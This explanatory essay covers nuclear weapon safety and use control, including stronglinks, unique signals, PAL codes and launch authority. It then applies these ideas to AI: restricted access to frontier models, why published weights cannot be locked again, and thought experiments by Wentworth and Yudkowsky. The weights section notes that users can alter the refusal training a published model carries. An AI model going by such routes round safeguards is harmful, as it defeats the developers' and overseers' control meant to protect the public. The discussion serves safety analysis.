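The comparison assumes that the ice cream and the padlock are in the same fire. In the first generation, the capacitor was not always next to the stronglinks, and Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that a hot spot could defeat a stronglink while the capacitor still worked. To address this, a later design put a small explosive pellet inside one of the stronglinks. The main explosive cannot go off unless the pellet is in line with the detonator, and the stronglink holds it out of line until the right signal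 arrives. The pellet is also the weaklink, so a fire that heats the stronglink also heats the weaklink inside it.

Like TRIGA's fuel, a weaklink relies on the properties of a material, so it needs no sensor to detect the fire. But with a weaklink, people have to choose the right material, put it in the right place and check that it is still there decades later.

### A maze that locks at the first wrong turn

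The signal that opens a stronglink is called the unique signal. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares it to a maze with two choices at every step and no way back, where one wrong turn leads to a dead end.

In the weapon, each turn is an "event", such as a short or long electrical pulse, which engineers label A or B. Steel teeth inside the stronglink encode the correct order. A correct event moves the mechanism forward one place, and a wrong one locks it in the safe position. Only a separate reset signal can then unlock it, and only in some models.

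A stronglink that allows only one try uses 24 events. If an accident produced As and Bs like coin tosses, the chance of the correct pattern would be

2^−24 = 1/16,777,216, or about 6 × 10^−8.

Stronglinks with a remote reset need longer patterns, because a faulty circuit could keep resetting them and sending another pattern. One such device uses 47 events, so a single random try has a 2^−47 chance of matching, or about 7 × 10^−15. Its designers allowed for a fault that lasted 30 days. At an illustrative rate of one try a second, such a fault would produce about 2.6 million tries. Over that many tries, a 24-event pattern would have about a 14% chance of coming up by accident, compared with about 1 in 54 million for a 47-event pattern.

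But real accidents are less random than coin tosses, because the layout of a circuit board or the order of wires in a cable makes some faults more likely than others, and broken equipment often produces repetitive signals. Engineers can't know all of these tendencies in advance, so they choose a pattern that they expect the tendencies to make less likely to occur by accident.

Mueller and colleagues start with a bad pattern: 23 As followed by one B. With coin tosses, its chance is the same as any other pattern's, 6 × 10^−8. Now suppose that a damaged circuit produces an A 23 times out of 24. The chance becomes

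(23/24)^23 × (1/24) ≈ 0.016,

or about 1 in 64, more than 250,000 times higher.

A pattern with 12 As and 12 Bs avoids this problem. If p is the chance of an A, the chance of the whole pattern is p^12 × (1 − p)^12, which is highest when p is one half, so any bias towards A or B makes the pattern less likely. At p = 0.7, for example, the chance falls to about 1 in 136 million.

Equal numbers of As and Bs are still not enough. The alternating pattern ABABAB and so on has 12 of each, but a loose wire swinging between two contacts could produce it with near certainty. The designers therefore also balance the pairs, so that each letter is followed by A about as often as by B. By the report's formula, if each event depends only on the one before, the chance of accidentally producing its example of a balanced pattern is at most about 1 in 8 million.

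Other rules exclude runs of more than four identical events, repeating cycles, symmetrical patterns and patterns too similar to those already in use. Computer programs check every possible sequence, and only a few tens pass. Mueller and colleagues admit that the choice of 24 events was partly engineering judgement. They wanted enough margin to allow for hidden weaknesses that might make the pattern 1,000 times more likely than calculated. That would raise the probability from 6 × 10^−8 to 6 × 10^−5, still below the 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 they wanted from each set of safety parts as a whole.

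This approach also removes the need to prove that all the wiring in a burning aircraft is safe. The wiring carries one event at a time and stores none of the pattern, so it has nothing to release in an accident. Crews even train with a different, deliberately repetitive pattern, in case some part of the system stores it and releases it later.

The unique signal only has to be unlikely to arise by chance, so its pattern is usually unclassified. Stopping a thief from using the weapon takes secret codes, which are a separate system. The stronglink also cannot distinguish a wise order from a mistaken one, so if an officer sends the signal because he has misread a radar screen, the weapon still works as designed. Neither stronglinks nor weaklinks can prevent this kind of authorised misuse.

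### When two barriers fail together

No laboratory can build enough copies of a part to show by testing that it fails less than once in a million accidents. Designers therefore use two sets of safety parts and aim for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in each. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same accident is

10^−3 × 10^−3 = 10^−6,

which is exactly Walske's limit. A third set, designed to work in normal conditions, brings the figure to 10^−9.

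Everything depends on the word "independently". Suppose that each set fails in 1 accident in 1,000, but a share s of those failures have a cause that defeats both sets at once, such as a blow that crushes them together. The chance that both fail is then about

s × 10^−3 + [(1 − s) × 10^−3]^2.

The shares in this table are illustrations, not measurements from real weapons.

| Share of failures in common | Chance that both sets fail | Compared with Walske's limit |
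|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10^−6 | Equal |
| 0.1% | 2 × 10^−6 | 2 times |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10^−5 | 11 times |
| 5% | 5 × 10^−5 | 50 times |

If 5% of failures have shared causes, those causes account for nearly all the remaining risk. Making each set ten times more reliable would then cut the total risk only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the sets were independent. A designer would often do better to look for shared causes.

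Brewer lists ways to keep the causes apart. Different teams can design the two sets, using different materials, forms of energy and locations in the weapon. The two stronglinks also need different unique signals, because one accidental sequence could open both if they used the same pattern. Space limits how far designers can separate the parts. Plummer and Greenwood say that separate weaklinks for the two stronglinks would be desirable, but that weapons do not always have them.

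Brewer acknowledges that Sandia's engineers have "asserted" that their weapons meet the limits. They rely on physical principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement, because no practical number of tests could prove it. A separate Sandia department, with its own funding, looks for flaws in the designers' case. This is a useful check, but the assessors and the designers work for the same institution.

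The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion adds little evidence that stronglinks work, because they have faced hardly any serious accidents, though many laboratory tests. The first weapon with the full new design, the B61-5 bomb, dates from 1977, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Nearly all of the 32 accidents happened before then. The last was in 1980, when a repairman in Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket down a missile silo and punctured a fuel tank. Hours later the silo exploded and threw the missile about a thousand feet, but the warhead survived intact.

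### Half the stockpile in 1990

Almost every weapon in the American stockpile of the 1970s needed changes to meet the new standard. Weaver says that both the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories were reluctant to pay for such a large refit. Instead, new weapons came with stronglinks and weaklinks, and the old ones stayed in service until they were due for replacement or modernisation.

Adoption of the new safety design was slow. In 1990 a panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell reported to the House Armed Services Committee on the safety of nuclear weapons. Weaver, citing the panel, says that only half of the weapons had the design, more than two decades after engineers first recommended it.

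After the Cold War, the United States shrank its stockpile, which helped safety, but it also cancelled the new weapons that would have replaced old ones. In 1998, Plummer and Greenwood reported that the oldest weapons still had no unique-signal stronglinks. The firing systems had no room for them, so engineers were trying to shrink other components. In 2012, Wolfgang wrote that all the modern weapons in the stockpile followed the three principles.

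Later improvements have mostly been small. Weaver wrote in 2014 that the B61-12 bomb was to get new stronglinks and weaklinks, but that more substantial safety proposals for it had been rejected because of their cost and development time. Design of new weapons stopped in the early 1990s, and many experienced people had left Sandia by the time engineers began work on the W76-1 warhead in the mid-2000s. Their successors had to track down the reasons for earlier design choices. A crew can operate a wooden bomb without understanding it, but the people who replace its parts need to understand it to do so safely.

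The American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists held a workshop on the subject in 2012. Weaver reports that participants were generally not very worried about the safety of existing warheads and were far more concerned about cost, command and control, cyber security and unauthorised use.

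## Deciding who may operate it

A warhead with perfect stronglinks could survive a crash and a fire but still explode for anyone able to send it the right signals. Use control deals with people who intend an explosion but have no right to order it. Stevens defines it by the chance that an adversary could cause a nuclear explosion once guards and fences have failed. Walske could set numerical limits for accidents, but Stevens thinks nobody can put a meaningful number on this chance, because it depends on who the adversary is.

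### A sentry with a carbine

In the late 1950s the United States began placing nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, though the weapons officially stayed in American custody. In December 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy went to see how custody worked in practice, along with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. By the usual account, they found an aircraft on a runway with nuclear weapons aboard, a foreign pilot in the cockpit and one young American sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave without orders, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

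Agnew had already seen a better remedy. Earlier that year, according to Stevens, Sandia engineers had briefed him on a switch that their colleague Don Wilkes had invented for safety. Troops put nuclear demolition charges in place by hand, so a safety device that detects falling or acceleration would not work in these weapons. Wilkes's switch instead closed only when it received a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Agnew realised that if only the proper authorities knew the series, the switch could also enforce custody.

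### What the lock blocks

The result was the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded lock that interrupts the circuits needed to arm a weapon until someone enters the right number. Because the lock is inside the weapon, it still provides protection when the weapon is on an ally's runway or has been stolen, unlike a bunker door. Designers also put the lock where nobody can reach it without taking the weapon apart.

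The first electromechanical PALs used four-digit codes, and later models used six or twelve digits. Later designs also limit wrong attempts. If a lock allowed ten attempts, for example, the chance of guessing the code would be 1 in 1,000 with four digits, 1 in 100,000 with six and 1 in 100 billion with twelve.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a weapon-safety manual, lists two other features that a warhead may have. One lets custodians disable critical parts on command, and the other disables the warhead automatically when it detects tampering. The chapter says only that all these measures "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Delay is useful if it gives soldiers time to recover a stolen weapon.

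A lock cannot stop someone who has the code, or a technician whose job is to open the weapon. The two-person rule covers some of these cases. It forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. Each of the two people present must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a lay operator could not be either of them. The rule fails if both people agree to break it or if one falls asleep.

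### Kennedy's order of 1962

In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, sent him a memorandum on how quickly the government could fit such locks in Europe. It is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Wiesner listed four things a lock might be for, in order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
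- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat
- making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it

He thought existing measures already achieved part of the first aim. The last aim would need weapons that destroyed themselves if anyone tampered with the lock, and nobody had yet developed such weapons.

Wiesner offered five programmes. The smallest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for take-off. On 6 June Kennedy chose the largest, which covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. Stevens puts the cost at 23 million dollars.

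Protection varied by weapon. Bombs and longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock. Some weapons that were hard to modify got a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. Wiesner had no lock to propose for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire, although it was likely to be among the weapons closest to the enemy.

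He also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, the White House could release it to the American custodian in the field, making the weapon as ready for use as it was before locks. The same lock can therefore put a weapon under the control of the president or a junior officer, depending on who knows the code.

Many officers disliked the locks. During the studies of 1961, some committees concluded that guards and procedures were enough. The armed services also insisted on changing the device's name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link". When the first locks reached Europe, their batteries and chargers had problems, and some officers complained that civilians had forced the equipment on them. Stevens recalls officers snubbing him over it. But commanders also wanted to be able to scatter their weapons in a crisis to avoid losing them all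 in one attack, and the locks let them do this without giving up control.

### A public signal and a secret code

PALs and stronglinks both wait for a coded input, so it is easy to confuse them.

| | Unique signal | PAL code |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Somebody intends to use the weapon | That person has authority |
| What it guards against | Fires, crashes and stray current | Thieves, rogue officers and allies acting alone |
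| Is it secret? | Usually not | Always |
| When the switch should close | As late as possible | Soon after a valid order |

A PAL code has to stay secret because it guards against thieves, who could use a published code, rather than against accidents such as fires. The last row comes from Stevens, who gives the difference in timing as one reason Sandia kept the two kinds of switch physically separate and gave them to different design teams. The Department of Defense calls use control and safety "inseparable", but it means that designers have to check that a use-control feature does not make the weapon less safe.

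The two did conflict in the B61-5 bomb. The F-4 fighters that carried it on alert in Europe were too old to send the unique signal in flight, so Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it on the ground when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be the latest practical moment. The Air Force instead bypassed the safety switch when it loaded the bombs, leaving them on alert with one of their two safeguards against accidental explosion disabled. Stevens and his colleagues raised this with senior managers, but he suspected they had not taken it high enough.

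### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman, a long-range missile that the Air Force kept in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for the missile until a feasibility report was ready.

Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974. According to the National Park Service, he was a launch officer for ten Minuteman missiles, with backup responsibility for forty more. Blair, who later founded Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, claimed that until 1977 the code for unlocking the missiles was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force told Congress no one had ever enabled a Minuteman with eight zeros.

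In his reply, Blair (2015) relied on documents as well as his memory. A 1973 technical manual shows a panel with eight dials and gives their normal setting as all zeros. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch on that panel, but none for entering a code first. By March 1978 the checklist included that step. Blair also quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles. According to that history, the command set out in 1977 to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. From then on, crews had to receive the code in the launch order.

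The denial may still be true in a narrow sense. According to the manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the equipment that unlocked the missiles. The zeros may therefore have been only the resting position of the dials, with the real code stored behind them. But a code already in the room would not have stopped the crew, whatever its digits. The official history is the strongest evidence on either side, and it supports Blair's most important point, that before 1977 the crews needed no secret from outside.

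The change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews. This meant more frequent shifts, so to compensate, it planned to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. Blair says officers had already been doing so for years, in breach of the two-person rule. To permit this, the command needed another way to restrain the officer who was awake.

Keeping a code secret also takes continuing work. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes airmen travelling to the launch sites to change the Minuteman codes, a job that takes up to 20 hours and needs extra guards.

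### Britain's bicycle key

The WE.177 was Britain's main air-dropped nuclear weapon from the late 1960s. Walker (2019) reports in *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme* that the stockpile reached 270 by 1977. The last bomb left service in 1998. In November 2007 the BBC programme *Newsnight* reported that crews armed these bombs with a small metal key like a bicycle lock's. The historian P. D. Smith (2007), in *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, found the story scarcely believable but true. The World Socialist Web Site (2007) added that the bomb had no other security. Both were retelling the same broadcast, so they do not confirm each other.

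Britain's political controls were much more elaborate. According to Walker, NATO's supreme commander had to ask for specific British permission before using the WE.177s based in Germany. Britain had also promised to consult the German government if there was time, and engineers installed a hotline between London and Bonn for this purpose. These arrangements governed who could give an order but put no obstacle inside the bomb. Having a key did not prove that someone had permission to use it, and whether that was dangerous depended on who guarded the keys and the bombs.

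The Ministry of Defence made a different argument about missile submarines. In a statement quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, it said that safeguards like PALs were "not relevant" because a launch took the coordinated effort of key individuals in a crew of 150. This is a fair answer to Wiesner's first aim, since one madman cannot launch the missiles, but a weaker answer to his third, which was to stop a group of officers who decide together to act without orders.

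A submarine also has a reason to avoid a lock that needs a code from home. If an attack destroyed London, the code might never arrive, and the submarine could not retaliate. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), an essay by a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the ministry, describes a communications system with several routes and fallbacks, built to carry a prime minister's decision in all foreseeable circumstances. The system serves the "always" half of always/never, which a lock on the missile would work against.

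### The president's menu

Everyone below the president who handles American nuclear weapons works under a two-person rule, but the president can order their use without anyone else's agreement. Aides and commanders may only advise him.

Most presidents have been lay operators in the sense used here, since they could not have explained how a warhead works or how a warning system fails. Jimmy Carter, who had trained in the Navy's nuclear submarine programme, came closer than most. The system does not require presidents to understand these things. The president carries a card with codes that prove who he is but do not unlock any weapon, and a military aide stays near him with a briefcase describing the available attacks. Carter reportedly sent his card to the dry cleaner's in a suit, and FBI agents took Ronald Reagan's away with his clothes after a gunman shot him in 1981.

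Planners had to shorten the nuclear war plans before a president could use them. The first integrated American plan, which took effect in 1961, offered little but one enormous attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had it divided into several main options, and later governments added smaller ones. The full plans are too detailed to absorb in a few minutes, so the president's military aide carries a summary in a briefcase. Robert Patterson, who carried the briefcase for Bill Clinton, compared the summary to the breakfast menu at Denny's, an American restaurant chain.

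A short menu makes the president less likely to choose an attack he didn't intend, but it doesn't help him judge whether to attack at all. One line on the page can stand for hundreds of warheads and for targets that officers selected years earlier. The menu moves expertise from the president to the planners, much as the wooden bomb moved it from the crew to the factory.

The president may also have very little time to decide. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take half that or less. Warning officers would use some of those minutes to check their data and reach the president, and the crews would need some to launch. Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide. This deadline applies only if the president wants to launch land-based missiles before enemy warheads can destroy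 them. Submarines at sea could retaliate later, and a president considering a first strike would have no such deadline.

If the president gives the order, the Pentagon sends the crews a message containing the unlock codes. Blair says the message is about as long as a tweet. The crews check that it is genuine, but it does not include the president's reasons for the order.

A PAL, like a stronglink, cannot distinguish a mistaken order from a sound one. Suppose the president orders an attack on Monday because enemy missiles are on their way, and gives the same order on Tuesday because of a false alarm. The weapon receives the same digits on both days, so a mechanism that uses only those digits must either allow both attacks or block both. Distinguishing the two orders would require information about whether the enemy missiles were real.

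In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers at the American air-defence headquarters and caused a false alarm of this kind, with screens showing a large Soviet attack. Officers found the error within minutes because they understood how the warning system worked and could check the radars and satellites directly. A president told only that the attack looked real would have lacked both that knowledge and the means to check.

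In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. A launch officer's training and equipment let him verify that an order is authentic, but not that the president who gave it is sane.

### Should somebody else have to agree?

Officers have a duty to refuse a plainly illegal order. In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said he would tell a president if an order was illegal and help find a legal alternative. But a mistaken order can still be legal, and a president might not ask for a commander's opinion.

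Some critics want to require formal consent from someone besides the president. In 2018 Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify that the order was valid, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal, before any first use of nuclear weapons. Several members of Congress have gone further and proposed banning a first nuclear strike unless Congress has declared war and authorised the strike.

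The simplest argument for such rules is that the government already requires at least two people to guard a warhead. A president can be ill, drunk, enraged or confused like anyone else, and a second person is unlikely to be impaired in the same way at the same time.

Opponents answer that requiring a second person's agreement gives an enemy another target and adds delay. An enemy who believed that Washington would hesitate might be more tempted to attack. Opponents also object that voters elect the president to command the armed forces but do not elect the defence secretary. Supporters concede that a president can get around the requirement by dismissing officials who refuse.

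Part of the disagreement can be put into numbers. Let q be the chance that a given launch order is mistaken, v the chance that the second person stops a mistaken order, and w the chance that he wrongly blocks a justified one or cannot be reached. Requiring consent stops more mistaken orders than justified ones if

qv > (1 − q)w, or q > w/(v + w).

If v is 50% and w is 10%, consent is better when more than 1 order in 6 would be mistaken. If v is only 10%, that threshold rises to half of all orders. These figures are invented, and the formula treats both kinds of failure as equally bad, though hardly anyone believes they are. A wrongly blocked retaliation might only be late, since the submarines would survive, but a mistaken launch cannot be called back.

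Much depends on v, which would vary with the kind of mistake. If the president is drunk, a sober defence secretary will probably notice. If the radar is wrong, both see the same false picture, and the second person adds little unless he has more time or better information. The case for requiring a second person's consent is therefore strongest for a first strike, where nobody has to decide within minutes and a president's bad judgement is a bigger worry than a faulty radar.

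### Who may use the strongest models

AI companies have begun to restrict who can use particular abilities of their models. Most of the strongest models run on computers the company controls, and customers use them over the internet, so the company can check who a customer is, block some kinds of request, watch for abuse and cut off access. As with a PAL, the operator cannot reach these controls.

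OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent example. On 1 September 2026 the company said Astra was its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cyber security, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version that OpenAI began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company said it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Later that month it dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

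Anthropic gave one model two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards for each. This arrangement lets a company offer the general public most but not all of a model's abilities.

A PAL has a simpler job because a nuclear weapon has one dangerous function, and orders to use it are rare and unmistakable. A language model handles huge numbers of requests, and the same question about a flaw in a program might come from an engineer who wants to repair it or an attacker who wants to exploit it. The company has to infer which from the customer's identity and the wording of the request, and it will sometimes refuse the engineer or help the attacker.

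Restricting access also does not prevent misuse by authorised operators. An approved tester with genuine credentials can misjudge which computers belong to his client and order an attack on somebody else's.

### Why published weights cannot be locked again

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer.

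The people who control a PAL's code can change it, and they know which weapons to visit. A developer who publishes a model's weights has no list of everyone who holds a copy. Suppose that 100,000 people download the model and the developer later persuades 99.9% of them to delete it. A hundred people would still have copies and, unlike someone who steals a bomb, could easily make more.

The user would also control any lock on a published model. Checks on a company's own computers do not come with the file, and the user decides whether to install any others. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests keeps that training when it is published, but the training is stored in the weights, which the user now has and can alter. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it. Special chips that ran only encrypted models could keep a lock in place, but the developer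 would then be distributing a sealed product whose weights users could not examine or change.

People who favour publishing weights see some of this as an advantage. Independent researchers can study a model without its maker's permission, a hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and no company can cut off a customer who has come to depend on the model. For a model that can do little harm, those benefits may easily outweigh the loss of control. But before publishing a model, the developer has to judge how much harm it could do. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability a year later, a company that hosts its own model can restrict it the same day, while a developer that has published the weights can only warn people.

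## When the user cannot see the danger in a request

Checking a customer's identity does not help when the customer is honest but does not know that his request is dangerous. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, imagined such a customer in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, which he published on an online forum in August 2020.

### A cheap generator for the garage

The user asks GPT-N, an imaginary successor to the language models of the time, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage. (Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the sun or a hydrogen bomb.) The generator works as intended, and he powers his house with it. He puts the plans online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean electricity.

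He never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. If he had asked, GPT-N would have answered yes, but his request didn't call for that information. Once enough people have the plans, somebody works out how to do it, and from then on anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

The user in this story gives a command that he intends and is entitled to give, and nothing malfunctions. Like the man who runs his car in a closed garage, he doesn't know what will follow. He also has no way to take the command back. Some people hoped to make AI safer by limiting it to actions that somebody could undo. Wentworth objected that sharing information is irreversible, and that an AI system that shares no information can do very little.

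His argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is valuable mainly because it can handle problems too complicated for people to follow.
2. The dangers in such problems are often not obvious to people either.
3. People do not ask about dangers they do not suspect.
4. Some users will therefore fail to ask about a danger that matters.

A system is therefore unsafe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions. In Wentworth's view, developers can either limit the AI to problems that people can follow, which gives up most of its value, or build a system that checks for danger itself.

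The first two premises do not always hold. People can understand a lot of useful work, such as translating a letter, and an AI system limited to such work might still be worth having. People can also see the dangers in some problems they cannot solve. Nobody could work out the best timetable for a thousand trains by hand, but anyone can see the danger in putting two of them on the same track at the same time. The argument is strongest where both the solution and its dangers are hard to see, as with the fusion generator.

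### One roll of the dice for the designer

The first reader to reply found the essay too obvious to be worth writing. Of course tools are not inherently safe, the reader wrote, and nobody would give a knife to a baby. Wentworth answered with a story about an aircraft that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. He thought it was the B-52, but the story is usually told about the B-17, a Second World War bomber. Pilots kept retracting the wheels by accident until someone attached a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever. Wentworth blamed the design more than the pilots.

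He then compared safety to rolling dice. A designer who deals with a hazard rolls once, and a good result protects everyone who uses the device afterwards. If the designer leaves the hazard to the users, they roll every time they use the device, and some rolls will come out badly.

When a technology has many users, even a poor designer can do better than careful users at preventing harm. Suppose each user who receives a dangerous design has a 99% chance of asking the right question before publishing it. With 69 such users, the chance that all of them ask is just under one half. From that point on, a designer with an even chance of building in the right check would be more reliable.

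This comparison works because a single published bomb design is enough to cause the disaster. When accidents add up one at a time, the average number of accidents matters more. An even chance that every saw lacks a necessary guard leads to far more injuries on average than 1 careless user in 100, at least until the designer learns of the first injuries and changes the saw.

An AI designer also has a harder job than a saw designer, who knows in advance that the hazard is a blade near fingers. GPT-N's designers may never have thought about fusion generators. Wentworth claims only that one good roll makes a system safe with respect to the problem the designer has considered. To protect users from problems nobody has considered, the designer would need a check that works on unfamiliar dangers.

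The aircraft story does not capture this difficulty. A pilot who reaches for the wrong lever knows what he wants, so a rubber wheel is enough to help him, but the fusion user gets exactly the machine he asked for. Another reader doubted that dangerous requests to an AI system would be as close to safe ones as the two levers were. Someone in the thread replied with a better comparison, a cockpit with many switches and dials where the instructions for extending the flaps nearly always work. But if one unrelated switch has the wrong setting, and it is between four and five on a Thursday afternoon, the same steps also retract the landing gear, which whoever wrote the instructions never noticed.

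### A wish for distance

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an older thought experiment, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a machine that does exactly what its user specifies. A tiny time machine inside it keeps resetting time until the chosen outcome occurs. The user is in a wheelchair, and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building.

The pump does not accept instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph to let its scanners identify his mother. He then sets the pump so that it is less likely to reset time the farther she is from the centre of the burning building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which meets the condition he set but does not save her. Each further attempt to specify the wish leaves out something else.

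| What the user specifies | How the pump can satisfy it | What he left out |
|---|---|---|
| His mother should be as far from the building's centre as possible | An explosion throws her out | She should survive |
| The same, but the building must not fly apart | She falls from a window and breaks her neck | She should survive any way out, not just this one |
| She should be outside the building's boundaries | The walls crumble, so there are no boundaries | She should be away from the fire |
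| He should not press the "regret" button | A burning beam kills him before he reaches it | He should be able to press it |

The pump has a built-in safety device, a regret button, and it avoids almost any future in which the user presses that button. This rules out futures in which he is unhappy and able to press it, but allows those in which he is dead.

If an outcome has an ordinary probability p and a reset probability r, its chance of being the final outcome is proportional to p(1 − r). In Yudkowsky's example, a fair coin with a 99% reset probability for heads and 1% for tails ends up 99 to 1 in favour of tails. Suppose that, without the pump, firefighters have a 1 in 10 chance of bringing the mother out alive and the gas main has a 1 in a million chance of exploding and throwing her out. If the user accepts every outcome in which she is at least 20 metres away, the explosion remains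 100,000 times less likely than the rescue. But if he rewards distance so strongly that the pump is a million times more likely to accept the explosion than the rescue, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue.

The disaster therefore depends on how strongly the user rewards distance. But even the gentler wish could easily fail, because firefighters also bring out people who have died.

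Yudkowsky thinks that adding conditions one at a time is hopeless. The user cares whether his mother is alive, but also whether she is burned, whether the rescue traumatises her and whether it kills someone else. He would probably accept the death of the family dog, but he would still prefer the dog to live. Any of these values could matter, depending on the path the pump takes, so Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He makes an exception for genies that are not very powerful or intelligent, and ordinary machines fall under it. A lift needs no moral values to take someone to the fourth floor, because it can do so little else.

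In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note because people were citing the essay as a claim that an advanced AI system could not understand human values. He says the essay is about how much a system has to value to grant wishes safely, not what it can predict. The fusion story illustrates this distinction, because GPT-N could have answered a question about the bomb, but that did not help a user who never asked.

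### Two knobs and one thermostat

Wentworth described the problem more generally in an earlier essay, *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*. His first example is a fridge that belonged to the design writer Don Norman. It had one knob labelled "freezer" and another labelled "refrigerator", so each appeared to set the temperature of its own compartment. But the fridge had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One knob adjusted the thermostat, and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so each knob affected both temperatures.

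Suppose the mechanism supplies 100 units of cooling, with 60 going to the freezer and 40 to the fresh food. To give the freezer 66 and leave the fresh food at 40, Norman has to raise the total to 106 and the freezer's share from 60% to about 62%. He has to turn both knobs to make one change, and he could not guess from the labels how far to turn each.

Wentworth uses "interface" for anything that translates between what people want and how a system works. When the system is simple, showing people how it works is usually enough. They can see from a handle that they should pull a door, and from a flat plate that they should push it. But even a summary of contract law would fill a book, so people hire lawyers. Wentworth takes the high cost of lawyers, accountants and programmers as a sign that interfaces to complicated systems are scarce. This is only suggestive evidence, because licensing rules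 also restrict who can practise law or accountancy.

The fusion user has a similar problem with mismatched concepts. He thinks of a generator and a bomb as completely different things, but to a physicist they may be slow and fast ways of releasing the same energy. Wentworth expects the mismatch to be far worse with neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, because their internal structure may not resemble human concepts at all.

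Language models have made some of this translation much easier since 2020. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, the security researchers Schneier and Raghavan (2026) repeat a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the answer is yes, in the cells of the eggplant. A current chatbot would rarely misunderstand the question that badly, and it can also draft a contract for someone who has never read one.

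But the customer may not be able to tell whether the contract is any good. Wentworth makes the same point about hiring human experts, where a non-expert often cannot tell good work from sloppy work. A lay user can now make a request much more easily than before, but that does not make it easier to notice what is missing from the answer.

### Learning from accidents and asking for help

The reader who had found the essay too obvious understood it better after Wentworth's explanation, but still thought it claimed too much, since accident rates can keep falling as people learn. This reader agreed that AI systems will eventually have to do most of the safety work themselves, but thought people could rely partly on human judgement until well after advanced AI arrives, and that AI would help them improve.

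Wentworth does not seem to have answered this directly. He could reply that people learn from accidents only if they survive them, find the cause and can change the device in time. After a plane crash, aviation regulators can ground that type of aircraft until its manufacturer fixes the fault. But after the first bomb made from a garage generator, everyone who had the plans would know that they could build one too. The objection is therefore persuasive for most uses of AI, where mistakes are small and visible, but much weaker where a single mistake could be irreversible.

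The same reader pointed out that users do not have to do all the checking themselves. Programmers use debuggers to find faults and type systems to reject some mistakes before a program runs, and large companies divide the work among many people. A user could likewise rely on tools and other people to help check an AI system's answers.

This helps a user who knows that he needs a check. The man with the generator did not know. If he had consulted an electrician about the wiring, he might have received excellent advice and still not heard about the bomb. A compulsory check does not depend on the user's suspicions. Where the law requires an inspection of new wiring, a homeowner gets one even if he does not understand what could go wrong. But somebody has to decide in advance which inventions need an inspection, and the inspector has to be able to recognise the danger.

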